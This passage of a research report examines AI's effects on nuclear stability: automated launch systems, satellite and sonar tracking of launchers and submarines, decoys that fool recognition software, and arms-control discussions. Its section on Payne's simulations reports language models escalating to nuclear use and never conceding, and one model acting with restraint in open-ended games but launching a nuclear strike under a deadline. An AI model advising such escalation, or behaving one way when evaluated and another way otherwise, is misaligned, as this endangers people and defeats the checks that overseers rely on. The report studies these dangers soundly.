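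Automation made another reassuring measure possible after the Cold War. Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, partly because each could reportedly restore its targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit the United States.

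In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system like Perimetr but based on AI, because new missiles were leaving too little time to respond. Most scholars, including those optimistic about AI in early warning, want people to keep control of nuclear launches. But the American proposal shows that pressure for automation can appear even in a country with a large submarine force.

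### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Perimetr was for defence, but a state could also automate its weapons to get its way. A threat to attack a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system might work in the same way.

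Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. The warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons at first, but respondents then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear attack. In some versions people would carry out the threat, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The members of Parliament (MPs) in the third experiment read both versions.

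| Automated threat compared with one that people would carry out | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No clear difference | Lower, by about 9 points |
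| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first experiment, people were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision on the automated threat. 20 per cent strongly opposed defying that threat, compared with 11 per cent for a threat under human control. The other two experiments left out the detail about the final decision because a real system might have an override, so they were harder tests.

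The results from MPs are the hardest to explain. They thought the two threats about equally likely to end in a nuclear attack, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a shorter article for a general audience, says simply that automation made the threats more credible, which is true of the public but not of the MPs, whose views matter more.

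The experiments also gave the threat an advantage that it would probably lack in reality. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. In the 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues had pointed out that automation is software, which is hard to show to an enemy. A state that automated its launches but couldn't prove it would lose control without gaining leverage. The surveys therefore show that a proven automated threat might work, but they didn't test whether any state could prove one.

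### Which governments would take the risk

Horowitz argued in 2026 that a state's willingness to adopt a fast but unreliable system depends mainly on its confidence in its second strike. The more certain a government is that it can retaliate, the less it gains from such a system. If it fears a disarming attack, the same system may look worth the danger. Horowitz and colleagues had made a similar prediction in 2019, and he made it central to the theory in the 2026 article.

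If this is right, the two main dangers in the research are connected. A state that learns to track its rival's launchers gives the rival a reason to automate its launches, which makes a false alarm on the rival's side more dangerous to the first state. A state with secure forces can keep people in charge of launches and doesn't have to treat a strange radar reading as an attack.

Horowitz points to the American military's lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear command said of a new bomber, "I like the man in the loop". Horowitz also points to Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones. Russia has talked about uncrewed bombers and has worked on the Poseidon nuclear torpedo. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than countries with more secure arsenals.

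Russia is an awkward case, though, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz attributes its interest in drones to its conventional weakness, which leads it to rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it isn't quite the same as doubting its second strike. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers, who, unlike drones, can refuse an order or join a coup. There are only nine nuclear states, and several of those worried about their second strike are also autocratic, so it will be difficult to tell these explanations apart.

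The survey experiments suggest another exception. A confident state might automate to bully a neighbour, even if nobody threatened its forces. Horowitz and colleagues considered this possible in 2019 but less likely than automation driven by fear.

Horowitz also thinks that many warnings about AI assume governments will behave foolishly. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want control over them, so both have reasons to reject an unreliable launch system. Those incentives are real, but the military whose crews operated the Patriot had them too. Horowitz's account of trust helps explain how such a military can still rely on a flawed system, since people are most likely to overrate a technology when it is new. The danger is greatest when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before anyone has fixed its flaws. Very slow progress would keep the system out of service,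 and very fast progress might fix the flaws before it is deployed.

Experience with AI seems to help people avoid trusting it too much. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another researcher on military AI, found that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to make this mistake. Training could reduce the problem, but it would do less for a government that understands AI's flaws and accepts them out of fear.

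### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An experiment with language models brought the question of machine advice to a wide audience in 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios concerned an ally's trust, a disputed resource, the fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime.

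On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected model was told.

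| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

News coverage of the study often repeated the figure of 95 per cent, which refers to two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. This second figure counts games in which at least one side used such a weapon, whereas the percentages in the table show that about three-quarters of individual players did.

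All-out war was rare. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice chose a slightly less extreme option that the accident rule then escalated to all-out war. Those two cases illustrate how competition and accidents combine, because an accident is much more dangerous when a player is already near the top of the escalation ladder.

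No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions or forms of surrender, not even a minimal concession. The most peaceful action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of the models' moves. Nuclear threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to back down.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. In one timed game, it showed restraint for most of the crisis, then on the last turn launched a nuclear campaign it described as "strictly limited". Evaluating it as an adviser using only open-ended scenarios would have made it look fairly safe.

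Payne's study is weaker evidence about machine speed. The deadlines limited the number of turns but did not rush the models' thinking, and the models wrote about 1,200 words of reasoning for each move. A losing player facing a deadline had a last chance to avoid defeat, so its position was closer to that of Ellsberg's desperate leader than to that of Petrov, who had minutes to decide. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

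The setting encouraged escalation in other ways. Every game had a winner, one of the two countries had a leader who liked taking risks, and in some scenarios the models were told that their country would lose its allies if it backed down. A model that starts a nuclear war in a game faces no consequence beyond losing the game. Much the same is true of human players, who also escalate. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, whose players had experience in the military, government or academia. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack.

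Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more cautious in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) directly compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes to the scenario. An article in War on the Rocks has since called for researchers to calibrate both the AI players and the games, and to run enough games to "move beyond anecdote".

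An experiment with human players comes closer to the original worry about governments. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The organisers randomly varied how much AI the rival had. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they kept trying to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI by itself will push people to escalate, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the players had no real missiles at risk.

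Simulated crises can show how a model responds to a situation, and sometimes how people reason about it. They can't provide the probability that a government will start a war, because in a real government, staff, generals and allies could object to a model's advice, and the leader deciding whether to follow it would expect to live with the result.

### The case that the simulations exaggerate AI's role

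The commentary in AI Frontiers objects that studies like Payne's distract from the ways people might start a nuclear war. It argues that no leader will give up the most important decision of their life. It makes the same points as Geist and Lohn about missing training data and manipulated inputs, and notes that governments have already pledged to keep human control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time.

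Payne would accept much of this. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that AI systems already advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI's main effect will be to change how people think about escalation and risk.

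The commentary is convincing about launch authority but goes too far when it treats even consulting an AI about a nuclear strike as politically unthinkable. Soviet leaders had VRYAN, and a machine can influence a leader's decision without being followed blindly. The commentary also notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, and the president's advisers had time to talk themselves out of them. An AI system that can list options within minutes will often supply those first ideas, even if a person makes every decision afterwards.

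## Whether nuclear forces have become easier to find, 2018 to 2026

By 2026, enough time had passed to test the earlier research's main prediction, that AI would make mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. If it was right, the governments that rely on these forces should also have begun to act as though they were more exposed. Launchers probably are easier to find than they were in 2018, but nobody has shown that an attacker could find nearly all of a major power's launchers at once. The case that submarines are becoming easier to find looks weaker than it did.

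### From a satellite image to a destroyed launcher

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, keep track of it and get a weapon there in time. AI helps most with recognition, because the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But AI can recognise a vehicle only after a satellite has detected it.

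Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, count about 100 satellites launched per year in the 2000s and more than 2,800 in 2023. The company Planet has 21 camera satellites that pass over a given place six times a day on average, and it plans to increase this to 30 passes a day. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 160 kilometres in the four hours between passes now, and could still travel 32 kilometres between passes under Planet's plan. An attacker would then need at least 64 warheads for one launcher, by the formula used earlier and assuming a kill radius of 4 kilometres.

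Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together for about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A camera satellite could have seen all four bases at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for following mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years, but it could have produced images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that share to an average of 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each.

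Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, and SatNews (2026) reports that groups of them can pass over the same point several times a day. But each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have covered, so matching one large satellite takes about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Leaving inflation aside, the price of covering an area has therefore fallen by half at most. The main gains are that a hundred satellites pass overhead more often than one and are harder to shoot down.

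MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021) simulated the whole task of tracking and attacking launchers, from satellite orbits to the pattern of warheads. Tracking them by radar would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the other side could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) had similarly concluded that simple countermeasures made persistent tracking doubtful under an earlier American plan, though Li thought the huge American arsenal still left the survival of China's launchers uncertain.

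Once satellites have detected a vehicle, software has to classify it. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a system that mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million ordinary vehicles per launcher. At RAND's figure of three W88 warheads per target, an attacker would need about 300 warheads per real launcher to hit all of these targets.

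A second look could remove nearly all of the false targets if its errors were independent of those in the first. Errors in successive photographs are usually related, because a lorry that looks like a launcher in one will look like one in the next. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as radar and radio signals, provides more independent checks, and AI is well suited to this.

A US Air Force experiment shows how badly recognition software can fail. The software learned to spot a missile from images taken at an angle. When tested on data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. RAND worried in 2018 that the owner of a tracking system might overrate it, and a false success rate like this one would make that more likely.

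An attacker can avoid much of this work by striking before the launchers leave home. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most nuclear weapons are at known places, including the garrisons where mobile launchers park. Only a few submarines at sea would be in unknown positions. This weakness is much older than AI, and a government can reduce it by sending out its launchers when relations get worse. Satellites may detect the launchers leaving, and Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker could feel pressure to strike before the launchers are gone.

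### How much of China's force would survive

The best-known published model of these problems concerns China. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) simulated a Soviet attack on China's nuclear forces in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in any of those years. Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low, because China had accepted this condition for decades.

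CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force for 2035. It assumes that in a crisis the launchers would leave their garrisons for underground sites, giving American sensors several chances to detect them on the way.

| Part of China's force | What survives an American first strike |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | Probably none |
| Silos, 2035, all holding nuclear-armed missiles | 2 or 3 missiles |
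| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

Thirty 425-kiloton warheads could destroy many cities, but CSIS notes that advocates of better American missile defences hope to stop an attack of about that size. The result for launchers on high alert also depends on American sensors continuing to improve.

These numbers are bad for China, but they are weak evidence about the effect of AI. The 1984 case shows that China was vulnerable long before anyone could have used machine learning to find its missiles. The silos do not survive because American warheads are accurate and the silos' locations are known. The launchers' survival depends most on their alert level, which the Chinese government decides. A better test of AI's effect would be to run the model twice with the same forces, changing only how quickly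 and reliably the attacker recognises a launcher.

CSIS also thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to use this advantage. If the United States had to keep half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. Conventional missiles could help, but many can't reach the silo fields deep inside China, and a war might already have depleted the supply.

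### Israel's hunt for Iranian launchers

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and targeted the mobile launchers that Iran would use to retaliate. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and had prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

This is a better guide than the failed Scud hunt of 1991 because Israel had prepared for years and had a great deal at stake, as Long and Green thought a nuclear attacker would. CSIS credits the success to intelligence work, infiltration, precision weapons and attack drones smuggled into Iran. It does not credit AI.

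About 240 launchers were left, by Israel's own count. That is a good result in a conventional war, because each launcher destroyed means fewer missiles landing on Israel, but it would be a catastrophe against a nuclear power. Even a 90 per cent success rate would have left 36. Israel also had twelve days to destroy launchers, while a nuclear power could fire its missiles in the first hour. Aircraft and drones can wait above an area for a launcher to appear only if their side controls the air, and CSIS doubts that the United States could do so over China.

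The US military used AI to help rank targets in its 2026 war on Iran. The number of targets it hit is weak evidence of how well it can find hidden launchers, because that number leaves out the launchers that escaped.

CSIS also cites Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers, in which drones flew out of cargo trucks and hit about 40 aircraft. The bombers were on known airfields, so the attack had little to do with tracking, but it supports Kent's old ranking, in which bombers on the ground come second only to submarines in port.

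### The physics of finding a submarine

Radar doesn't reach far into seawater, so hunters mostly listen for submarines. Submarines have become quieter while shipping has made the oceans noisier. A listening device has to classify sounds as submarine or noise thousands or even millions of times an hour. If its operators make it more sensitive, false alarms soon overwhelm them, but if they make it less sensitive, it misses quiet submarines.

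Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, considers a hypothetical American hunt for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each patrols 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each patrol area. The assumptions strongly favour the hunters, who know the boundaries of each area, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres an hour, so a pair needs 62.5 days to cover one area.

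If the missile submarine stays still, the hunters will find it within that time. If it moves about, it may slip into water they have already searched, and the chance of finding it within t days is roughly

1 − e^(−t/62.5)

The table extends Stefanick's example to other detection ranges, using the same formula. The 10-kilometre row is the original case.

| Detection range | Chance of finding one submarine in 60 days | Chance of finding all five |
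|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 38% | Under 1% |
| 10 km | 62% | 9% |
| 20 km | 85% | 45% |
| 40 km | 98% | 90% |

Snyder and Pelopidas were right to insist on detection range, because the answer depends so heavily on it. If sound spreads equally in all directions, doubling the range takes a gain of 6 decibels. AI that improved the detection of signals in noise by that much would be a serious problem for these five submarines, though their owner could cancel the gain by making them 6 decibels quieter. Even with the longer range, the hunters would have to keep tracking each submarine they found until they had found the rest.

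American submarines have much more room to hide. Stefanick assumes their patrol areas are at least ten times larger, so a search would take about ten times as long. Following them with relays of underwater drones would be no easier. The searchers can't predict a submarine's route, so wherever one drone runs low on power, another must already be within signalling distance. With drones 10 kilometres apart, covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, and their signals might reveal their positions.

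Radar satellites and magnetic sensors are also limited. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres on the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. The waves from a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres are undetectable. A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times farther away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the best quantum sensors might reach a few kilometres, or 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit, and would first have to separate the signal from much larger natural changes in the field. With a sensor range of 5 kilometres, a daily scan of the whole area where American submarines could patrol would take about 10,000 drones in the air, about as many as the airliners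 flying at any moment.

### What AI adds at sea

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) compared the technologies expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. It found a real improvement in detection only from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Sanchez called the improvement evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

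Stefanick gives a reason to expect neural networks to help the defender more than the hunter. They learn best from plenty of data about one place, and a navy can record its home waters continuously and knows which sounds came from its own ships. A hunter far from home has less data and often has to work with faint signals, on which the published systems are still less accurate.

The opposing case rests on a longer timeframe and on combining many sensors. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the task of countering new ways of detecting missile submarines "may be insuperable". Their study looked 30 years ahead (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, 2020), while Stefanick looks about 20. Both could be right, but so far the studies that give detection ranges and count the sensors suggest that submarines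 remain hard to find.

China is building the most ambitious sensor network. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe five layers of sensors from the seabed to space, and report that China and Russia shared tracking data in real time during an exercise in August 2025. The network may well make the western Pacific more dangerous for American attack submarines, but American missile submarines don't need to go there. The network would also protect China's own missile submarines, which could strengthen its second-strike capability.

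China's submarines do need the help, but experts disagree about how much. CSIS calls them far noisier than American and Russian submarines and probably not survivable. Stefanick quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that they were "not so loud" that the US Navy could be sure of finding them in a crisis. The number at sea matters as much as the noise. China keeps one missile submarine on patrol at a time. In Stefanick's example, the hunters have a 62 per cent chance of finding one submarine within 60 days, but a 9 per cent chance of finding all five if five are at sea. The hunters could also wait outside the port and follow a single submarine when it leaves.

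### Decoys, jammers and attacks on satellites

Geist changed his mind between the 2018 paper he wrote with Lohn and his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, and came to expect that AI would help those hiding nuclear forces more than those looking for them. Most of the technical work published since then supports his later view.

Some ways of hiding launchers are quite crude. A country can put netting over roads so that a satellite can't tell which stretch has a launcher under it. If it builds two decoys for each launcher and the attacker can't tell them apart, the number of targets triples. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile carrier that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, which would have been impossible to pick out among the hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran also suggest that AI could generate false radio traffic for hundreds of cheap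 decoy transmitters.

A hider can fool recognition software without having a copy of it. Researchers have built a substitute system that does the same job, found images that fool the substitute, and shown that these often fool the original as well. A 2020 conference paper described ways to defeat 13 recently proposed defences against such attacks. Nobody has found an attack that beats every defence, so the seeker still has a chance. But a hider can save its best tricks for a war, when the seeker won't have time to learn from its mistakes.

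Stefanick thinks AI would improve deception at sea but not transform it, because a navy can already play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Attacking the sensors is the riskiest way to hide. In a crisis, a country could shoot down radar satellites and move its launchers unobserved. The other side might see this as preparation for a nuclear attack, especially if the satellites also helped to warn of missile launches. Shooting down satellites may also be losing its value as large groups of small satellites replace a few big ones. Jamming and decoys will probably stay useful for longer, and they are less likely to start a war.

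### Could a large lead in AI change the answer?

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on the end of mutual assured destruction, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked what AI would have to achieve to break deterrence. They told 80,000 Hours in an interview that an attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or stopping the retaliatory strike with missile defences. They thought AI could help with each but would probably not be enough for any of them.

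Much of their argument is that an attacker couldn't be confident of success, because it would have to find every launcher and submarine at the same moment and couldn't rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system knew with certainty where all of China's weapons were. Cyberattacks are also hard to rehearse, because testing one on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most uncertain part of the analysis and the most plausible way for AI to matter. A cyberattack that only delayed the order to retaliate could give the attacker more time to find launchers.

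Some countries have also prepared for losing their communications. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed.

The argument assumes that the rival has time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible, and Lalwani agrees that a very fast jump in capability could change the calculation. Winter-Levy's best reply is that many countermeasures need no advanced AI. A country that is years behind can still hang netting over a road or drive its launchers faster. This reply is strong for launchers but weaker for computer networks, where the side that is behind may not know what it needs to fix.

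Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, hacked phones, drones and sensors in space now make it possible to track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles, that nobody could reliably track until recently. Bracken compares this to car insurers, whose phone apps record where customers drive and can tell a parent from a teenager by how they brake and turn. The comparison illustrates well what AI can do with rich data, but the driver has installed the tracker in return for a discount, and a missile crew can leave its phones behind. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies that reach the opposite conclusion, that American prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining".

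The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge raised a different doubt in 2019, arguing that technology is seldom the root cause of escalation. The Cold War partly supports this view, since the United States wanted to find Soviet submarines before it built the means to do so. A state that doesn't want to disarm its rival has little use for a good tracker. But the rival can see only the tracker and not the state's intentions, so by Kent's arithmetic it has reason to worry either way. Technology can therefore make a crisis worse even when it didn't cause it.

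### Russia's Poseidon and China's silos

If governments believed that AI was exposing their nuclear forces, they should have begun to protect those forces. Geist and Lohn saw an early sign of this in Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered drone torpedo. But Poseidon appeared on Russian television in 2015, and when Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018, he described it and other new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. The design fits that explanation better. A torpedo avoids interceptors by travelling underwater, but the submarine that carries it still has to survive a first strike. Poseidon is evidence that Russia worries about its ability to retaliate, but that worry was clear long before modern AI.

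China's build-up is larger and harder to explain. CSIS expects 350 new silos by the 2030s. Silos are a strange choice for a country afraid of its missiles being found, because private researchers located the silo fields in commercial satellite images. They make more sense if China plans to launch under attack, but in CSIS's account it has only three early-warning satellites and no mature system for doing so. Silos would also use up more of an attacker's warheads. At two per silo, the United States would need 700 to attack all 350.

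China does worry that its nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. The Japan Times (2024) describes talks at which the Chinese side kept raising its ability to strike back, and traces the concern to times when the United States made nuclear threats and China couldn't respond. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), written before the research on AI and nuclear stability began, noted that new American capabilities might put strong pressure on China to expand its force, or to give up assured retaliation for a posture such as launching on warning. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* identifies the threat as missile defence, which could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

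Survivability can't fully explain the build-up, though. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* describes a country that lived with real vulnerability for several decades without trying to match its rivals. Something must have changed to make that vulnerability intolerable. Better American sensors are one possible cause, but China also became much richer, and its relations with the United States got worse. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) emphasises politics and reports that Chinese officials want to stabilise the political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons. If Zhao is right, reassurance about AI and satellites would do little to slow the build-up.

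### Signs that would point to AI

Most of what Russia and China have done would make sense if machine learning didn't exist. Some actions would be better evidence than others.

| What a government does | What it most likely fears |
|---|---|
| Builds weapons that fly or swim around interceptors | Missile defence |
| Builds silos and prepares to launch under attack | Losing its forces on the ground, to accurate warheads or better tracking |
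| Moves launchers more often, covers roads and buys decoys | Being found, by human analysts or by AI |
| Tests its decoys against image-recognition software | AI |
| Changes its exercises to mislead systems that learn from them | AI |

The last two would be hard to see from outside, and a government has good reason to keep them secret. Timing is easier to check. A sudden change in how a country hides its launchers, made after a rival demonstrated a new AI system, would be better evidence than the continuation of a programme from 2015.

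Comparing countries could help too. Britain depends entirely on submarines, while Russia and China have many road-mobile launchers. If governments fear AI tracking and believe the technical studies, Russia and China should be spending much more on new ways to hide their launchers than Britain does on new ways to hide its submarines. If they were only worried about American power in general, they could just as well buy more warheads, as China has been doing.

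## What arms control did with the research, 2019 to 2026

Studying a government's silos and torpedoes is an indirect way to learn what it fears. In 2018 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tried a more direct way by bringing experts from rival nuclear states together to discuss AI. Arms control specialists turned these discussions into proposals, and governments later took up one of the ideas, a promise that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Researchers between 2017 and 2020 had worried at least as much about a rival's ability to find the weapons.

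### What experts in each region feared

SIPRI's two-year project held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019, and another in New York for people from all the regions. Experts from these regions wrote essays for three volumes called *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the volume on Europe and North America, Saalman (2019) the one on East Asia, and Topychkanov (2020) the one on South Asia. The contributors wrote in a personal capacity, so the essays show what informed people in each country thought, which may differ from their governments' views.

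SIPRI's definition of strategic stability requires each country to believe that no rival could cripple its nuclear deterrent. Under this definition, stability declines as soon as a country wrongly loses that belief, even if all its launchers are as safe as before.

Boulanin's volume warned mainly that armed forces would adopt AI prematurely and overlook its limits. It described systems that work well on familiar tasks, fail badly on slightly different ones, and are easy for an opponent to deceive. Better testing could reduce the risk of premature adoption. The volume also warned that a state might change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believed that a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation.

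The discussion in Beijing was more about the imbalance of power. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's volume, gave the clearest account of the fear that AI would expose China's missiles. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on mobile missiles so that an American president can't be sure of destroying them all, which Chinese strategists call "first-strike uncertainty". Li Xiang thought AI might remove that uncertainty by working out the missiles' deployment rules, routes and launch sites. China would then have to keep its weapons on higher alert, and both sides would be more inclined to strike first, a danger Schelling had described in 1958.

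An attacker who has worked out the rules governing launchers' movements, and so knows their routes and launch sites, can aim at a short list of places without having seen a launcher for hours. This avoids much of the problem of following a moving target. It also calls for a different defence, and Li Xiang suggested that China use AI to redesign its missiles' routes around the timing of satellite passes.

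The evidence that AI could do this was thin. Li Xiang cited a 2017 study in which researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. The network took 42 minutes to search for Chinese sites, a job that would have taken a person nearly 60 hours, and was right about 90 per cent of the time. But such sites usually stay in one place, and the network had trouble with camouflaged ones. Li Xiang also cited a Reuters report of June 2018 on a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles with AI. The report is stronger evidence that the United States wanted this ability than that it had it.

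Other Chinese contributors were more cautious. Cai Cuihong thought better tracking would hurt China and Russia most, since both rely mainly on mobile missiles, but added that the necessary target recognition and sensor integration remained extremely difficult. Cai also saw a possible benefit, because a country that can see its rival's forces clearly may trust it more. Jiang Tianjiao suspected that people were exaggerating AI's military importance, much as they had with cyber weapons, and argued that political intentions matter more than technology. Cai's discussion of tracking cites Geist and Lohn, so the SIPRI essays don't independently confirm what RAND's workshops concluded.

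Russian contributors feared a combination of American technologies. Vadim Kozyulin listed missile defence, cyberattacks, electronic suppression, and hypersonic and space weapons, which together might make a decapitating first strike possible. Vasily Kashin described the Poseidon torpedo as a way to strengthen Russia's second strike. Saalman found that Russian experts shared the Chinese fear of failing to detect a disarming attack, and thought this fear could lead both countries to automate more of their nuclear forces.

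Arie Koichi of Japan thought AI could weaken the American promise to defend Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons, and wanted both countries to have a say in talks about these technologies. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun of South Korea pointed out that Russia's Poseidon torpedo would blow up its reactor along with its warhead, and asked for such weapons to be put on the agenda of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

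Researchers had the least evidence about South Asia. In 2020 India's published plans for AI were mostly civilian and Pakistan's set only general goals. But participants in the workshops on East and South Asia openly discussed whether China or India might give up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They usually gave American progress in missile defence and precision weapons as the reason, and thought AI made the problem worse. In more recent writing from the region, Sethi (2026) puts fears about the survival of second-strike forces first among four ways AI could weaken deterrence. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, concentrates on conventional forces, where AI may speed up weapons, leave less time for decisions and make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, so these pressures could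 affect a real crisis.

### Harm before anything is in service

Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues brought the project together in June 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They found that military competition in AI can damage relations between nuclear states before any state has put AI into its nuclear forces. A government may see a rival investing heavily in AI, even for other purposes, and conclude that its own retaliatory forces will one day be at risk. Because AI is software, outsiders cannot inspect the capability and correct the mistake.

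The report described five ways in which a frightened government might respond:

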